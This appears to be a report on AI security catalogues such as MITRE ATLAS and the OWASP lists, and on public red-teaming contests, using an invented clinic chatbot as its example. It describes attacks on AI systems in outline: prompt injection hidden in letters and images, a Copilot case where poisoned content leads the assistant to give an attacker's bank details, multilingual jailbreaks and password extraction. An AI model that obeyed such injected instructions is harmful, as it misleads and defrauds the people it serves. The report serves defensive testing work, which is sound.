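MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The basic entry in ATLAS is a technique, or method of attack, such as poisoning training data. MITRE groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage. It also lists mitigations (defences) and case studies that describe whole attacks step by step. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, 14 of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder trying to reach an AI system behaves much like any other intruder. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practise on.

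A tester can go through the tactics in turn and ask what an attacker could do at the clinic. Patients can send messages but can't reach the model's internal workings, so the tester can skip attacks that need that access. An attacker could get in through referral letters and do damage in the booking calendar. Arpashree warns in *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI* that this only works if an organisation knows which AI agents it has and what they can reach. The clinic could list these in an afternoon, but a charity whose employees have each connected their own assistant to the shared files might find it much harder.

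OWASP's lists are shorter and easier to start with. OWASP (2026) published its latest list of risks for language-model applications on 3 August 2026. The table gives the ranking from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), with an invented example of each risk at the clinic.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A referral letter contains hidden instructions |
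| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The chatbot reveals another patient's appointment |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The chatbot has permission to cancel anyone's booking |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The supplier installs a model that someone has tampered with |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the examples used to train the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | One user runs up a huge bill for model usage |
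| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The chatbot confidently gives the wrong dose |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | A patient extracts the chatbot's instructions, which include a password |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A search of stored letters returns another patient's letter |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The booking system runs code that appears in a reply |

OWASP (2025) released a separate list for AI agents in December 2025. It treats the model as something that takes actions, whereas the first list treats it as one component of an application. The clinic's chatbot changes bookings, so its tester would need both lists.

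AVID and AIID hold individual records. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews both databases for the telecoms company Orange. In AVID, a "vulnerability" is a general weakness and a "report" is a concrete example of one. Contributors classify each entry by whether the problem affects security, ethics or performance, and by the stage of development at which it arises. A tester could look up the model behind the clinic's chatbot to see whether anyone has already reported a flaw in it.

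AIID defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Each record names the system, the organisation that used it and the people it harmed. Many incidents aren't attacks, such as when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The database is most useful when the tester writes the threat model, because it has examples of what can go wrong and who gets hurt.

### One attack in four catalogues

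Arpashree summarises an ATLAS case study about Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An attacker manipulates what Copilot reads, so when an employee asks for a supplier's bank details, Copilot gives the attacker's account number and shows files that make the answer look genuine. The employee then pays the attacker, who never had to take over anyone's account.

ATLAS already contains this attack. The other rows of the table show where it would fit under each project's own definitions.

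| Record | How it would describe the attack | What a tester could do with the entry |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | A sequence of techniques, including prompt injection, that ends in financial harm | Try the same sequence on another assistant and see which step a defence stops |
| OWASP's list | An example of prompt injection and of misinformation | Check that the test plan covers both |
| AVID | A security weakness in Copilot, with a report on this example | Check whether another assistant has the same weakness |
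| AIID | An incident if someone lost money or nearly did, otherwise an "issue" | Show a manager what such an attack could cost |

The clinic's tester could adapt the ATLAS sequence by planting a letter with a false phone number for the local pharmacy, then asking the chatbot for the number. The OWASP list would remind the tester to try this kind of attack but would help less with planning the steps.

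Some of these classifications are debatable. If Copilot could make the payment itself, the attack would also be a case of excessive agency. AVID's classification, as Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce it, has no category called prompt injection, so a contributor might file the attack under "adversarial example", and a tester who later searched for prompt injection could miss it. AIID's classification depends on whether there was a real victim. Arpashree names none, so the attack might count only as an issue, AIID's term for a potential harm.

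None of the four entries is a ready-made test. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE and its partners have also written scripts that imitate attackers, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. They planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's free tool for simulating attacks. A working script would probably help a student team more than another hundred catalogue entries.

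### Who writes and checks the entries

MITRE's staff maintain ATLAS with help from outside contributors. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Siemens and the hospital company HCA Healthcare, for their part in the latest phase of work. The project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It also gave the public new ways to propose entries through the website and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

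| ATLAS release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

The September figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and the November ones from Arpashree. For the release of 27 May 2026, the numbers of tactics and techniques come from MITRE (2026), the number of case studies and the total used to work out the number of sub-techniques come from CyberDefenders, and the number of mitigations comes from EC-Council, a training company. Releases are monthly, so the totals have probably risen since. Techniques and sub-techniques together grew by about 52% in eight months, while mitigations grew by 35%. One mitigation can address many techniques, so this doesn't prove that defences are falling behind, but new entries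 may alert a small organisation to more threats without adding many defences it can use.

Cunningham and Dotter don't explain how MITRE decides which proposals to accept. MITRE labels each technique by the strength of its evidence, and "feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. Arpashree's claim that every technique traces back to something that actually happened is therefore too strong, unless laboratory work counts.

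The case studies also include both criminal attacks and companies' tests of their own systems. MITRE cites an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that caused losses of more than $77 million. In another case, described by CyberDefenders, Microsoft's own red team attacked an internal system in 2020. A tester can learn from both, but the number of case studies is a poor measure of how often criminals attack AI.

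Security companies supply some of the newest material. The October 2025 update included 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques from Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents. Zenity also contributed to the case study of SesameOp, a backdoor whose operators sent it commands through OpenAI's programming interface, so the traffic looked like ordinary AI use. The case study helps people who monitor a company's network, but it would hardly change how the clinic tests its chatbot. Firms like Zenity know these attacks well, but they also gain when a catalogue highlights the attacks their products stop. A bank or a software company is also much more likely to contribute than a village clinic.

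Hundreds of practitioners vote on OWASP's ranking. In 2026, the project checked their vote against actual incidents for the first time. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort. The ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to the vote and one-quarter to the incidents.

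The choice of weights matters because the two sources disagreed sharply. Suppose each gives a risk a score from 0 to 10, and the final score is:

Score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

Voters ranked prompt injection first and misinformation near the bottom. In the incident data, misinformation ranked near the top, and prompt injection would have missed the top ten on those data alone. The project's leaders gave the vote 75% of the weight so that one year of noisy data could not override the practitioners' judgement. Suppose, for example, that prompt injection scores 10 in the vote and 1 in the incidents, while misinformation scores 2 and 9. Their final scores are 7.75 and 3.75, whereas with equal weights both would score 5.5.

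Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count, which is that teams fight prompt injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This may be true, but the low count could have other causes. A public vulnerability database mainly lists flaws in named software, so a clinic that lost a day's bookings to a hidden instruction would have little reason to file an entry. A classifier could also record the leak that an injection caused and miss the injection. Organisations' own logs of attempted and successful attacks would be better evidence. Until someone collects them, the ranking is best read as informed opinion that has been only partly checked. Prompt injection still belongs in the clinic's tests because the laboratory evidence for it is strong.

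AVID and AIID also depend on contributions from the public. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs AVID and gives each entry an identifier and a short description. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs AIID. Krawczyk and colleagues found that AIID's basic fields, such as the date and the system, are filled in for nearly every record. The optional fields, which can include the type of harm and the attacker's intent, are mostly empty. A tester can therefore search for incidents involving chatbots but can't reliably separate deliberate attacks from accidents.

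### What the catalogues leave out

Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's public site, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and ten reports, none from 2024 and two from 2025. One of the two 2025 reports concerns a small model that judged the sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country, a problem someone had already pointed out on Twitter in March 2022. The reviewers take the 2025 reports as a sign that the project is still active. But AVID is a poor place to learn about current attacks, since the vulnerabilities they counted all predate the spread of AI agents. The lack of an entry for a model is also almost no evidence that the model is safe.

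AIID is far larger. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a count of 1,366 incidents in March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. But the clinic's tester might still read dozens of records before finding one about a booking system.

Counts taken from these catalogues also need checking. Krawczyk and colleagues repeat another paper's finding that 53.6% of 500 attacks in a "MITRE ATLAS" dataset targeted models. ATLAS had only 57 case studies in May 2026, so the 500 attacks can't all be ATLAS case studies, and the percentages can't be used to describe what ATLAS contains.

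The most detailed comparison of ATLAS with other sources comes from Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*. They work for Japan's AI Safety Institute and sorted known attacks into 11 types, some with subtypes. They then looked for each in ATLAS and found five missing:

- Attribute inference, which works out a private detail about someone in the training data.
- Property inference, which reveals a general fact about the training data, such as the share of patients with a disease.
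- Prompt stealing, which reconstructs a prompt from what the model produced in response.
- Adversarial fine-tuning, which retrains a model so that its safeguards stop working.
- Rowhammer, which disturbs a computer's memory chips by accessing them over and over.

How much these gaps matter depends on the system. The clinic rents its chatbot, so it could do nothing about Rowhammer even if ATLAS covered it in detail. Attribute inference would matter to a hospital that trained a model on patients' records, and a tester there who relied on ATLAS alone might never think of it.

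Kiribuchi and colleagues found that the attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, omitted code injection and adversarial fine-tuning. They also criticised NIST for describing the same attack under several headings, with three identifiers for model poisoning. Their comparison favours their own simpler scheme, but the complaint is fair because a beginner could easily count one attack three times. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft focused on agents, and it is taking comments until 18 December.

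It is unclear whether MITRE has since filled the five gaps in ATLAS. The comparison used a release from before MITRE changed "ML" to "AI" in its technique names. ATLAS has grown a great deal since, but mostly in its coverage of agents and language models. Arpashree's account of the additions since October 2025 covers stolen credentials, poisoned tools, corrupted memory and web pages designed to trick browsing agents, but none of the five missing attacks. Because that account is only about agents, the omission is weak evidence that the gaps remain. Testers concerned about one of these attacks can search the current release for it.

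Arpashree identifies another gap in ATLAS, which has no technique named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), although it added a case study of an attack on an MCP connection in January 2026. Arpashree writes for Akto, which sells testing for these connections. The gap is partly in the labels, because ATLAS already covers attacks on the tools an agent uses. The missing label makes these attacks harder to look up, but testers may never think of an attack that ATLAS leaves out entirely.

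MITRE has also begun to add AI to its main catalogue, ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists techniques that target or use AI among the October additions. This may help small organisations indirectly, since a company that looks after a charity's computers is more likely to know ATT&CK than ATLAS.

### Paid bug reports and free probes

A catalogue entry can't be used to find weaknesses until someone turns it into a test. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has an AI security team called 0DIN that pays researchers who discover new ways to manipulate AI systems, then turns some of their discoveries into tests called probes. *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces a free scanner with 179 community probes, covering 35 families of weakness, and six more taken exclusively from the paid reports. Mozilla says each of those six had worked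 against AI systems in actual use.

The scanner runs on garak but adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans and reports that compare models. This helps people who don't use a command line, though somebody still has to set the scanner up. Mozilla scores the six special probes with a tool that measures how much prohibited content a model produces. These probes could show whether the clinic's chatbot will give dangerous instructions, but would be less useful for checking whether it reveals someone else's appointment.

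Mozilla's managed edition, for paying customers, includes nearly 500 probes based on attacks that are not yet public, more than two and a half times the number in the free release. The difference is smaller than the count suggests if many of the 500 are variations on a few tricks. Even then, customers can test for an attack and defend against it before other organisations have heard of it.

The delay gives suppliers time to respond before criminals learn of an attack, and income from customers may help pay the researchers who find the next one. Releasing everything immediately could therefore leave the clinic worse off.

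Whether the delay harms the clinic depends mostly on who can fix the flaw. Suppose the companies that make the models block 400 of the 500 attacks before publication. The clinic is then safe from those 400 without running any probes. The other 100 need a change to each application, such as a limit on which bookings a chatbot can open. Paying customers can make that change during the embargo, while the clinic doesn't know that it needs to. In this invented example, the two-tier release widens the gap only for those 100 attacks.

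Mozilla could reduce this disadvantage by giving a few trusted testers free early access, on condition that they keep the attacks secret. University cybersecurity clinics would be good candidates because each one helps several organisations a year. A few dozen clinic supervisors could also keep an embargo more easily than thousands of small organisations.

Mozilla already offers free security assessments because, it says, many organisations have no red team. An assessment takes a few minutes to set up and reports how often prompt injection, jailbreaks and data extraction succeed, alongside the rates for leading models. Mozilla says the offer is for "enterprise AI deployments", which might discourage a ten-person charity from applying. It does not say in the announcement whether the assessments use the undisclosed probes. If they do, small organisations get a brief look at what customers pay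 for. The charity would still need help to check the results and fix any problems.

### Downloads, translations and tests

A small organisation can benefit from a catalogue without reading it, because courses and toolkits draw on it. Direct use is harder to establish. OWASP (2026) reports that people downloaded the new list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, and that the project has passed 30,000 members on LinkedIn, up from more than 25,000 in March. These are signs of real interest, but the announcement doesn't break down either figure by country, language or size of organisation, so we can't tell how many of the downloads came from small organisations.

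OWASP has made some effort to reach people who don't read English, and lists translations of its language-model guidance into Hindi, Greek and Korean. Translators have to catch up with each new edition, though, and the Greek and Korean versions listed are of the 2025 edition, in which excessive agency ranks sixth. Anyone can join the project's weekly meeting, but it is at 2:30 in the afternoon, US Eastern time. That is 1:00 in the morning in India and 4:30 in the morning in South Korea, which makes it harder for volunteers there to help shape the list.

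The meetings are free, but volunteers need employers who can spare their time. Security companies can do so and have a commercial reason to, and they also fund the project. OWASP (2026) thanked eight new sponsors in March, including Fujitsu and several AI security firms. Without these sponsors, there might be no list to translate. But their influence could tilt the list towards problems that large customers pay to solve. Reserving a few seats for charities or public clinics would be a cheap safeguard.

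Mappings between frameworks are another common measure of success. An appendix to the 2026 OWASP list links its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. A hospital group can use it to show an auditor that one piece of work meets several sets of requirements. But a mapping only links documents, so the hospital group could complete the exercise without testing its chatbot.

A claim that a test "covers" a share of ATLAS is as vague as the same claim about a course. A tester could count prompt injection as covered after typing one hostile message into the chat window. Testing five techniques in 20 variations each could easily protect the clinic better than trying 80 techniques once each. A useful test report would therefore list the routes the tester tried under each technique.

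If even a modest share of readers took no action, download counts would greatly overstate how many did. If one download in ten led to a test, and one test in four led to a repair, 10,000 downloads would produce 250 repairs. Both fractions are guesses, and OWASP's announcement gives no figures to replace them. The project could collect some by asking a random sample of downloaders, three months later, what they had tested and changed.

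A small experiment could show whether the catalogues improve the tests themselves. An instructor could plant flaws in a chatbot, some that match catalogue entries and some that don't, and count how many each student team finds. Half the teams would get the OWASP lists and some relevant ATLAS case studies, and the other half only a description of the chatbot. Teams with a catalogue would probably find more of the listed flaws, but they might stop looking once they had worked through the entries and miss a danger specific to that chatbot, such as confusing two patients with the same name.

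## Public red-teaming exercises and online contests

Public exercises bring in outsiders who may try attacks that no catalogue has recorded. The first large-scale exercise for AI took place at DEF CON in August 2023, where participants produced 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. According to the White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), the organisers would give the data to the AI companies so that they could improve their models, and would publish a full report later. The hardest question to answer about these events is still whether companies then fix anything.

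### Running an exercise

The UNESCO playbook *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) explains how to run an exercise for people with no technical training. It grew out of a session where diplomats and UNESCO staff tested AI models for bias against women and girls.

Before the clinic invites 20 patients to attack a copy of its chatbot, it needs a doctor to decide what to test, a facilitator to plan the session, and a technician to provide the chatbot and a way to record conversations. The playbook also recommends about one helper for every 20 participants and the backing of a senior manager. The chatbot's developers can help, but they shouldn't control the exercise.

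The team then picks a narrow question that gives people something to attack, such as "Will the chatbot reveal another patient's appointment?" rather than "Is the chatbot safe?" At the briefing, the facilitator explains the rules and hands out prepared messages with blanks to fill in, so nobody has to start from an empty screen. Patients chat with the bot and flag any reply that seems to break the rules. If the topic could be distressing, the clinic should offer them support.

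Afterwards, reviewers read every flagged reply and discard the false alarms. If the patients held 200 conversations and flagged 30, and the reviewers confirmed 12, the chatbot failed in at least 6% of conversations. The clinic sends its supplier a report covering the question, the method, examples, likely causes and recommended changes. Six months or a year later, it checks what the supplier has done.

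The playbook is clear and practical, but one of its examples could teach beginners to infer bias from too little evidence. A model assesses two pupils with the same marks, David and Chineme. It presents David's future success as expected and Chineme's as dependent on getting opportunities, which the playbook treats as a possible sign of gender bias. But a model can word the same assessment differently each time, and the difference could also reflect ethnicity, since Chineme is a Nigerian name. A better test would collect perhaps 20 replies for each of several names and have someone rate them without seeing the names. Chowdhury and colleagues themselves warn against drawing conclusions from a single biased result.

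Participants need no IT skills, but the facilitator must understand generative AI well, and the technical team needs substantial knowledge of models and testing platforms. The playbook therefore recommends hiring an outside organisation if the budget allows, and gives the nonprofit Humane Intelligence as an example. All four people who wrote the playbook work there, so they have a stake in this advice, but a charity without technical staff would probably need such help.

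### Three exercises in late 2024

Humane Intelligence helped run three large exercises in late 2024. The first was an online contest for ARIA, a NIST programme that assesses the risks and impacts of AI. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Participants attacked three language models in three scenarios.

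The three scenarios were a television guide that had to avoid spoilers, a meal planner that had to respect people's diets, and a travel planner that had to stick to facts. These stood in for more serious risks. For example, NIST (2025) used spoilers to represent private or dangerous information. Participants could also succeed by getting a chatbot to withhold something it was allowed to share, so a chatbot couldn't pass by refusing everything.

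Such clear rules address a common complaint about public exercises. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* reports that DEF CON's review called public red teaming of a model impossible, partly because documentation of what models are supposed to do is so fragmented. ARIA avoided much of this problem by testing applications with stated rules instead of models in general.

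Even so, reviewers often couldn't tell whether a chatbot had broken its rules. In NIST's initial annotations, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't decide 111 times (15% of the cases where they reached that question). A smaller, calibrated set of judgements had 49 yes answers and 218 no answers. Neither set measures the red teamers' success rate, because both also include conversations with ordinary users and tests with fixed prompts.

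NIST published example risk scores out of 10 for three applications, and red teamers exposed more risk than fixed prompts in only two of them. A travel planner scored 0.72 with fixed prompts and 2.88 with red teamers, and a television guide scored 2.29 and 3.55. But a meal planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts, a handful of questions about a Fourth of July cookout, and only 3.39 with red teamers. The comparison is rough because the scores combine different questions for each kind of test. It still makes sense for a small organisation to try a few ordinary requests before recruiting a crowd of red teamers.

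Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, state that five organisations submitted seven applications to the wider pilot. The report came out in November 2025, about a year after the contest, and is mainly about measuring risk rather than recording repairs.

Humane Intelligence and a US government partner invited ARIA's 30 best scorers to an in-person event in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. Four companies supplied targets: Meta's Llama model, Anote's AI platform, Synthesia's tool for making video avatars, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now owned by Cisco. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For instance, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked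 in languages such as Russian and Gujarati. Participants also found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use.

The government never published the report on CAMLIS. A participant confirms this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. Company staff attended the event and could have started repairs at once, but neither The Decoder nor Kennedy and colleagues report any repairs. Small firms that had built products on Llama had no official report to learn from.

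Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran the third exercise with Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024, testing for cultural bias rather than security. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* reports that 54 experts from nine countries took part in person and more than 300 people joined online. Participants tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and wrote as ordinary users would. In half a day, the experts got 1,335 biased replies from the models, or about 25 per expert.

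In the headline results, a single message was enough for 86.1% of the successes, but the scoring system rewarded single messages because IMDA wanted to turn them into automated tests. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for the rest, but these shares don't show how often attempts in each language succeeded. If participants also sent 69.4% of their messages in regional languages, the models were equally biased in both groups of languages. IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills affected this result and calls the findings indicative.

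The full report was meant to urge developers to fix their models, according to a newspaper article on Magzter. IMDA planned to use the data to build benchmarks for cultural bias, which could help developers for years. But the organisers' summaries of all three exercises describe flaws without reporting that any developer fixed them.

### A second contest in Singapore

In January 2026, IMDA ran another challenge, on data leaks. More than 80 people from 14 countries had three hours to extract hidden tokens from seven simulated applications, built in English and then translated into a language from each country. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

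| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the request's purpose through language or dialect | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Using unusual spellings or encodings | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Exploiting authority, politeness or local customs | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

IMDA concludes that the regional versions were more vulnerable to most types of attack. The gap is large for unusual spellings, but the success rates for disguised tasks are almost equal, and attacks based on authority or customs worked better in English. IMDA describes the English applications as consistently putting their safety rules ahead of disguised tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 46% success rate of those attacks.

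Part of the difference may come from practice. Participants attempted the same seven challenges in both languages, so anyone who started in English already knew what to look for when they switched. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Redteaming Challenge* (2026) describes one participant who needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get data from an application in English, but succeeded at once in Khmer. However, the two successful requests were worded differently. A fairer test would randomly assign the starting language and use careful translations of the same attacks.

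In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, a Singapore official says that safeguards which look strong in English can fail unnoticed in other languages. The clinic should test its chatbot in every language its patients use, and repeat each attack, because IMDA found that the same message could fail once and succeed the next time. One challenge used an invoice image containing an instruction that became readable only when the software shrank the image. A scanned referral letter could hide an instruction from a receptionist in the same way.

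The applications were simulations with no live product to repair, so IMDA published possible fixes that any developer, including the clinic's supplier, can use for free. One fix is to run a check outside the model on each action before the system carries it out.

### Gandalf and its players

In *Gandalf*, an online game from the security company Lakera, players try to make a chatbot reveal a password, and the defences get stronger as they advance. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) released 279,000 attacks from the game with their paper *Gandalf the Red*. An attack counts as successful if it extracts the password, and this test avoids many of the judging errors that affect toolkits.

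Pfister and colleagues also measure security by player instead of by message. Their attacker failure rate is the share of players who never succeed. Suppose 100 players send 12 messages each, and 30 of them succeed on their last message. The attack success rate is 2.5% (30 of 1,200 messages), but the attacker failure rate is 70%. A manager who saw only the 2.5% might not realise that 30% of determined attackers would succeed.

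This way of counting doesn't show that players learn. They see each reply and can adapt, but they may also succeed just by trying more times. If every message had an independent 10% chance of working, about 65% of players would succeed within ten tries without improving. Reaching a high level is also weak evidence of learning, because the people who keep playing may have been good from the start. To measure learning, Lakera could give returning players a defence they hadn't seen and compare their success per message with that of new players.

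The data are more useful for improving defences. Pfister and colleagues found that restricting a chatbot to a narrow task, combining several defences, and taking a user's earlier messages into account helps. They also found that security instructions in a prompt can make a chatbot less useful even when it doesn't refuse anything. For the clinic, these findings support a chatbot that handles little besides bookings. But all the attacks came from the person chatting, so the data are less informative about instructions hidden in letters.

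### Prize contests and tester networks

Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for leading AI developers, runs contests with cash prizes on a platform called Arena. Gray Swan (2025) reports that a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute drew 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models, and that 62,000 of the attacks (about 3.4%) succeeded. The participants shared $171,800, or roughly $2.77 per successful attack.

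Gray Swan relaunched Arena on 20 October 2026 with a contest to hijack AI agents using hidden instructions. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes. In Arena's first contest, in 2024, skilled players could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. The targets are now agents that browse the web and take actions, which require much more technical skill to attack.

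Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The company has had to work hard to keep the platform's online community at about 15,000. The new Arena therefore offers training certificates, a route to paid testing for top performers, and beginner challenges that stay open between contests. This could help a student team practice for free, since someone else pays for the models. The Arena is too new to show how many beginners will reach the harder challenges.

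Microsoft takes a different approach with its External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says the company has funded 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its tests. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI* (Pistorius, 2026) reports a $25,000 gift to the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for one of its groups. If all 18 labs received that much, the total would be $450,000.

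The gifts have no conditions, so the labs can choose their own questions and Microsoft can't promise any particular result. The network might find flaws that an American team would miss, especially in other languages. A small organisation would benefit mainly through safer Microsoft products or published research, because the alliance doesn't offer to test other companies' chatbots.

### Who takes part and who owns the findings

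| Exercise | Who can enter | Reward | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, 2024 | Any adult living in the US | Top scorers went to CAMLIS | NIST's report |
| CAMLIS, 2024 | ARIA's 30 best scorers | None reported | A short paper and press reports |
| Singapore, 2024 | Selected experts, plus online participants | None reported | IMDA's summary and full report |
| Singapore, 2026 | People nominated by partner institutes | Token prizes | IMDA's report |
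| Gandalf | Anyone online | None reported | 279,000 attacks |
| Gray Swan's public Arena | Anyone online, under its rules | Cash prizes and possible paid work | Summaries of contests |

People from outside computing can do very well. The best player on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. In another blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, the CAMLIS participant describes reaching the top 30 with a humanities PhD and skill with language. But open entry doesn't produce a cross-section of the public, because players need to hear about the contest and have free time, a good connection and usually English. The winners are an even more select group, so their success is weak evidence of how the clinic's receptionist would do.

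Pay is also very uneven. Someone who sends hundreds of messages without winning a prize earns nothing, though sponsors may still learn from the attempts. Successful attacks are cheap compared with professional testing, at $2.77 each before the cost of running the contest. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, asks whether such exercises protect the public or use it as a resource. They can do both, since many players enjoy the challenge and some find work through it, but an organiser who needs several days of effort from every participant should pay them all.

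Organisers also decide who can learn from the findings. NIST planned to publish anonymised conversations from ARIA, according to its *ARIA Program Companion Document*. Gray Swan's private arenas require vetted testers to sign nondisclosure agreements. Secrecy is reasonable while a developer fixes a dangerous flaw, but it shouldn't last indefinitely. The CAMLIS findings could have warned small firms using Llama to test it in more languages, without revealing any working attacks. An agreement signed before the exercise could set a publication date and stop a sponsor from withholding the whole report.

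### Finding flaws, teaching people and giving them a voice

There is strong evidence that these exercises find flaws. Participants repeatedly got systems to break their rules, and the large contests drew far more attempts than most organisations could make alone. The counts are a poor way to compare exercises, though, because the targets, scoring and definition of success differ, and the wording of the instructions may affect what people find.

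There is much less evidence that participants learn lasting skills. Before the 2026 contest, IMDA gave everyone hands-on training and practice on Gandalf. All of them then solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six solved all seven challenges in both languages. Many already worked in AI or cybersecurity, and IMDA's report includes no test results from before the training, so these results can't show what the training added. The Integrity Institute's *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (2025) describes a workshop where practitioners, civil society groups and regulators tested a virtual therapist and a history tutor. The workshop gave participants useful insights, but this doesn't show that they could test a chatbot at work.

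Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. This is plausible, though he has a reason to be optimistic because he heads a company that needs new testers. Contest rules can also hinder learning. In the Singapore contest, players earned more points for solving a challenge before others and couldn't work together. These rules keep a contest fair, but beginners would probably learn more by discussing failed attacks with a partner.

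Public exercises can also influence which harms developers look for. Before the 2024 challenge in Singapore, experts from each country named the kinds of bias that worried them most. India's group prioritized caste and South Korea's prioritized physical appearance, in addition to the nine categories in IMDA's summary table. If developers adopt the resulting benchmarks, people in those countries will have helped decide what gets tested. But the experts were chosen with partner institutes, and patients or factory workers might have named other problems. A public vote on the categories would give more people a say, even if most of them never attacked a model.

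An exercise can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. Participants at CAMLIS found 139 ways round safeguards, but the exercise gave the public little influence because the official report was never published. A library workshop might find nothing new but still teach 20 people to distrust a confident chatbot. Organisers should state which result they want before they choose participants and a scoring system.

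### Help for small firms or security theater

Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises give small and medium-sized firms testing they couldn't otherwise get. A start-up couldn't recruit 457 volunteers by itself, but an outside organiser can supply the platform, the rules and the reviewers. Even one session could reveal problems that the start-up's staff had stopped noticing.

Few firms appear to have received such help. Five organisations submitted applications to the ARIA pilot and four supplied targets at CAMLIS, so the two American events reached at most nine. One of those was Meta, and another now belongs to Cisco. Kennedy and colleagues don't report what any small firm changed afterwards, so their claim is still a prediction about a larger programme, though a reasonable one.

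Feffer and Sinha use the term "security theater" to criticize exaggerated claims for red teaming. Kennedy and colleagues, who agree that red teaming is not a complete solution, designed their exercises to answer two other criticisms, that company teams are too similar to each other and that standard lists of harm are too general. Recruiting more varied testers can help with both problems, but it does not stop a company from advertising its participation without fixing the flaws.

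The two positions are compatible because an exercise can find real flaws and a company can still use it as security theater by treating attendance as proof of safety. Finding out how often this happens requires records of what developers did after the exercise.

For each confirmed flaw, the organisers could record when they told the developer, what the developer changed, and whether the attack and several variants still worked six months later. They would also need a comparison group, because developers update their models all the time and some attacks would stop working anyway. Suppose an exercise finds 200 minor flaws, and the organisers report a random half of them at once and the rest after six months. (They should report serious flaws immediately.) If 70 of the 100 reported attacks have stopped working by then, compared with 50 of the others, reporting closed about 20 extra flaws, with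 a margin of error of about 13 either way. The true benefit might be larger, since one repair could also block some of the unreported attacks.

Showing that an exercise builds skill requires different evidence. When too many people apply, organisers could draw lots for places and later test both the participants and the people who missed out, as they might for a course. They could also ask whether participants had tested a system at work and request a copy of the report, with private details removed. If the participants found no more flaws than the people who missed out, the exercise might still be worth running to find weaknesses, but organisers should not describe it as training.

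To support the claim about small firms, organisers should publish how many such firms supplied systems, how many confirmed flaws each one had, and how many passed a retest. The clinic could ask a prospective supplier for the same figures. If a supplier says only that it took part in a famous contest, the clinic has very little reason to trust its chatbot.
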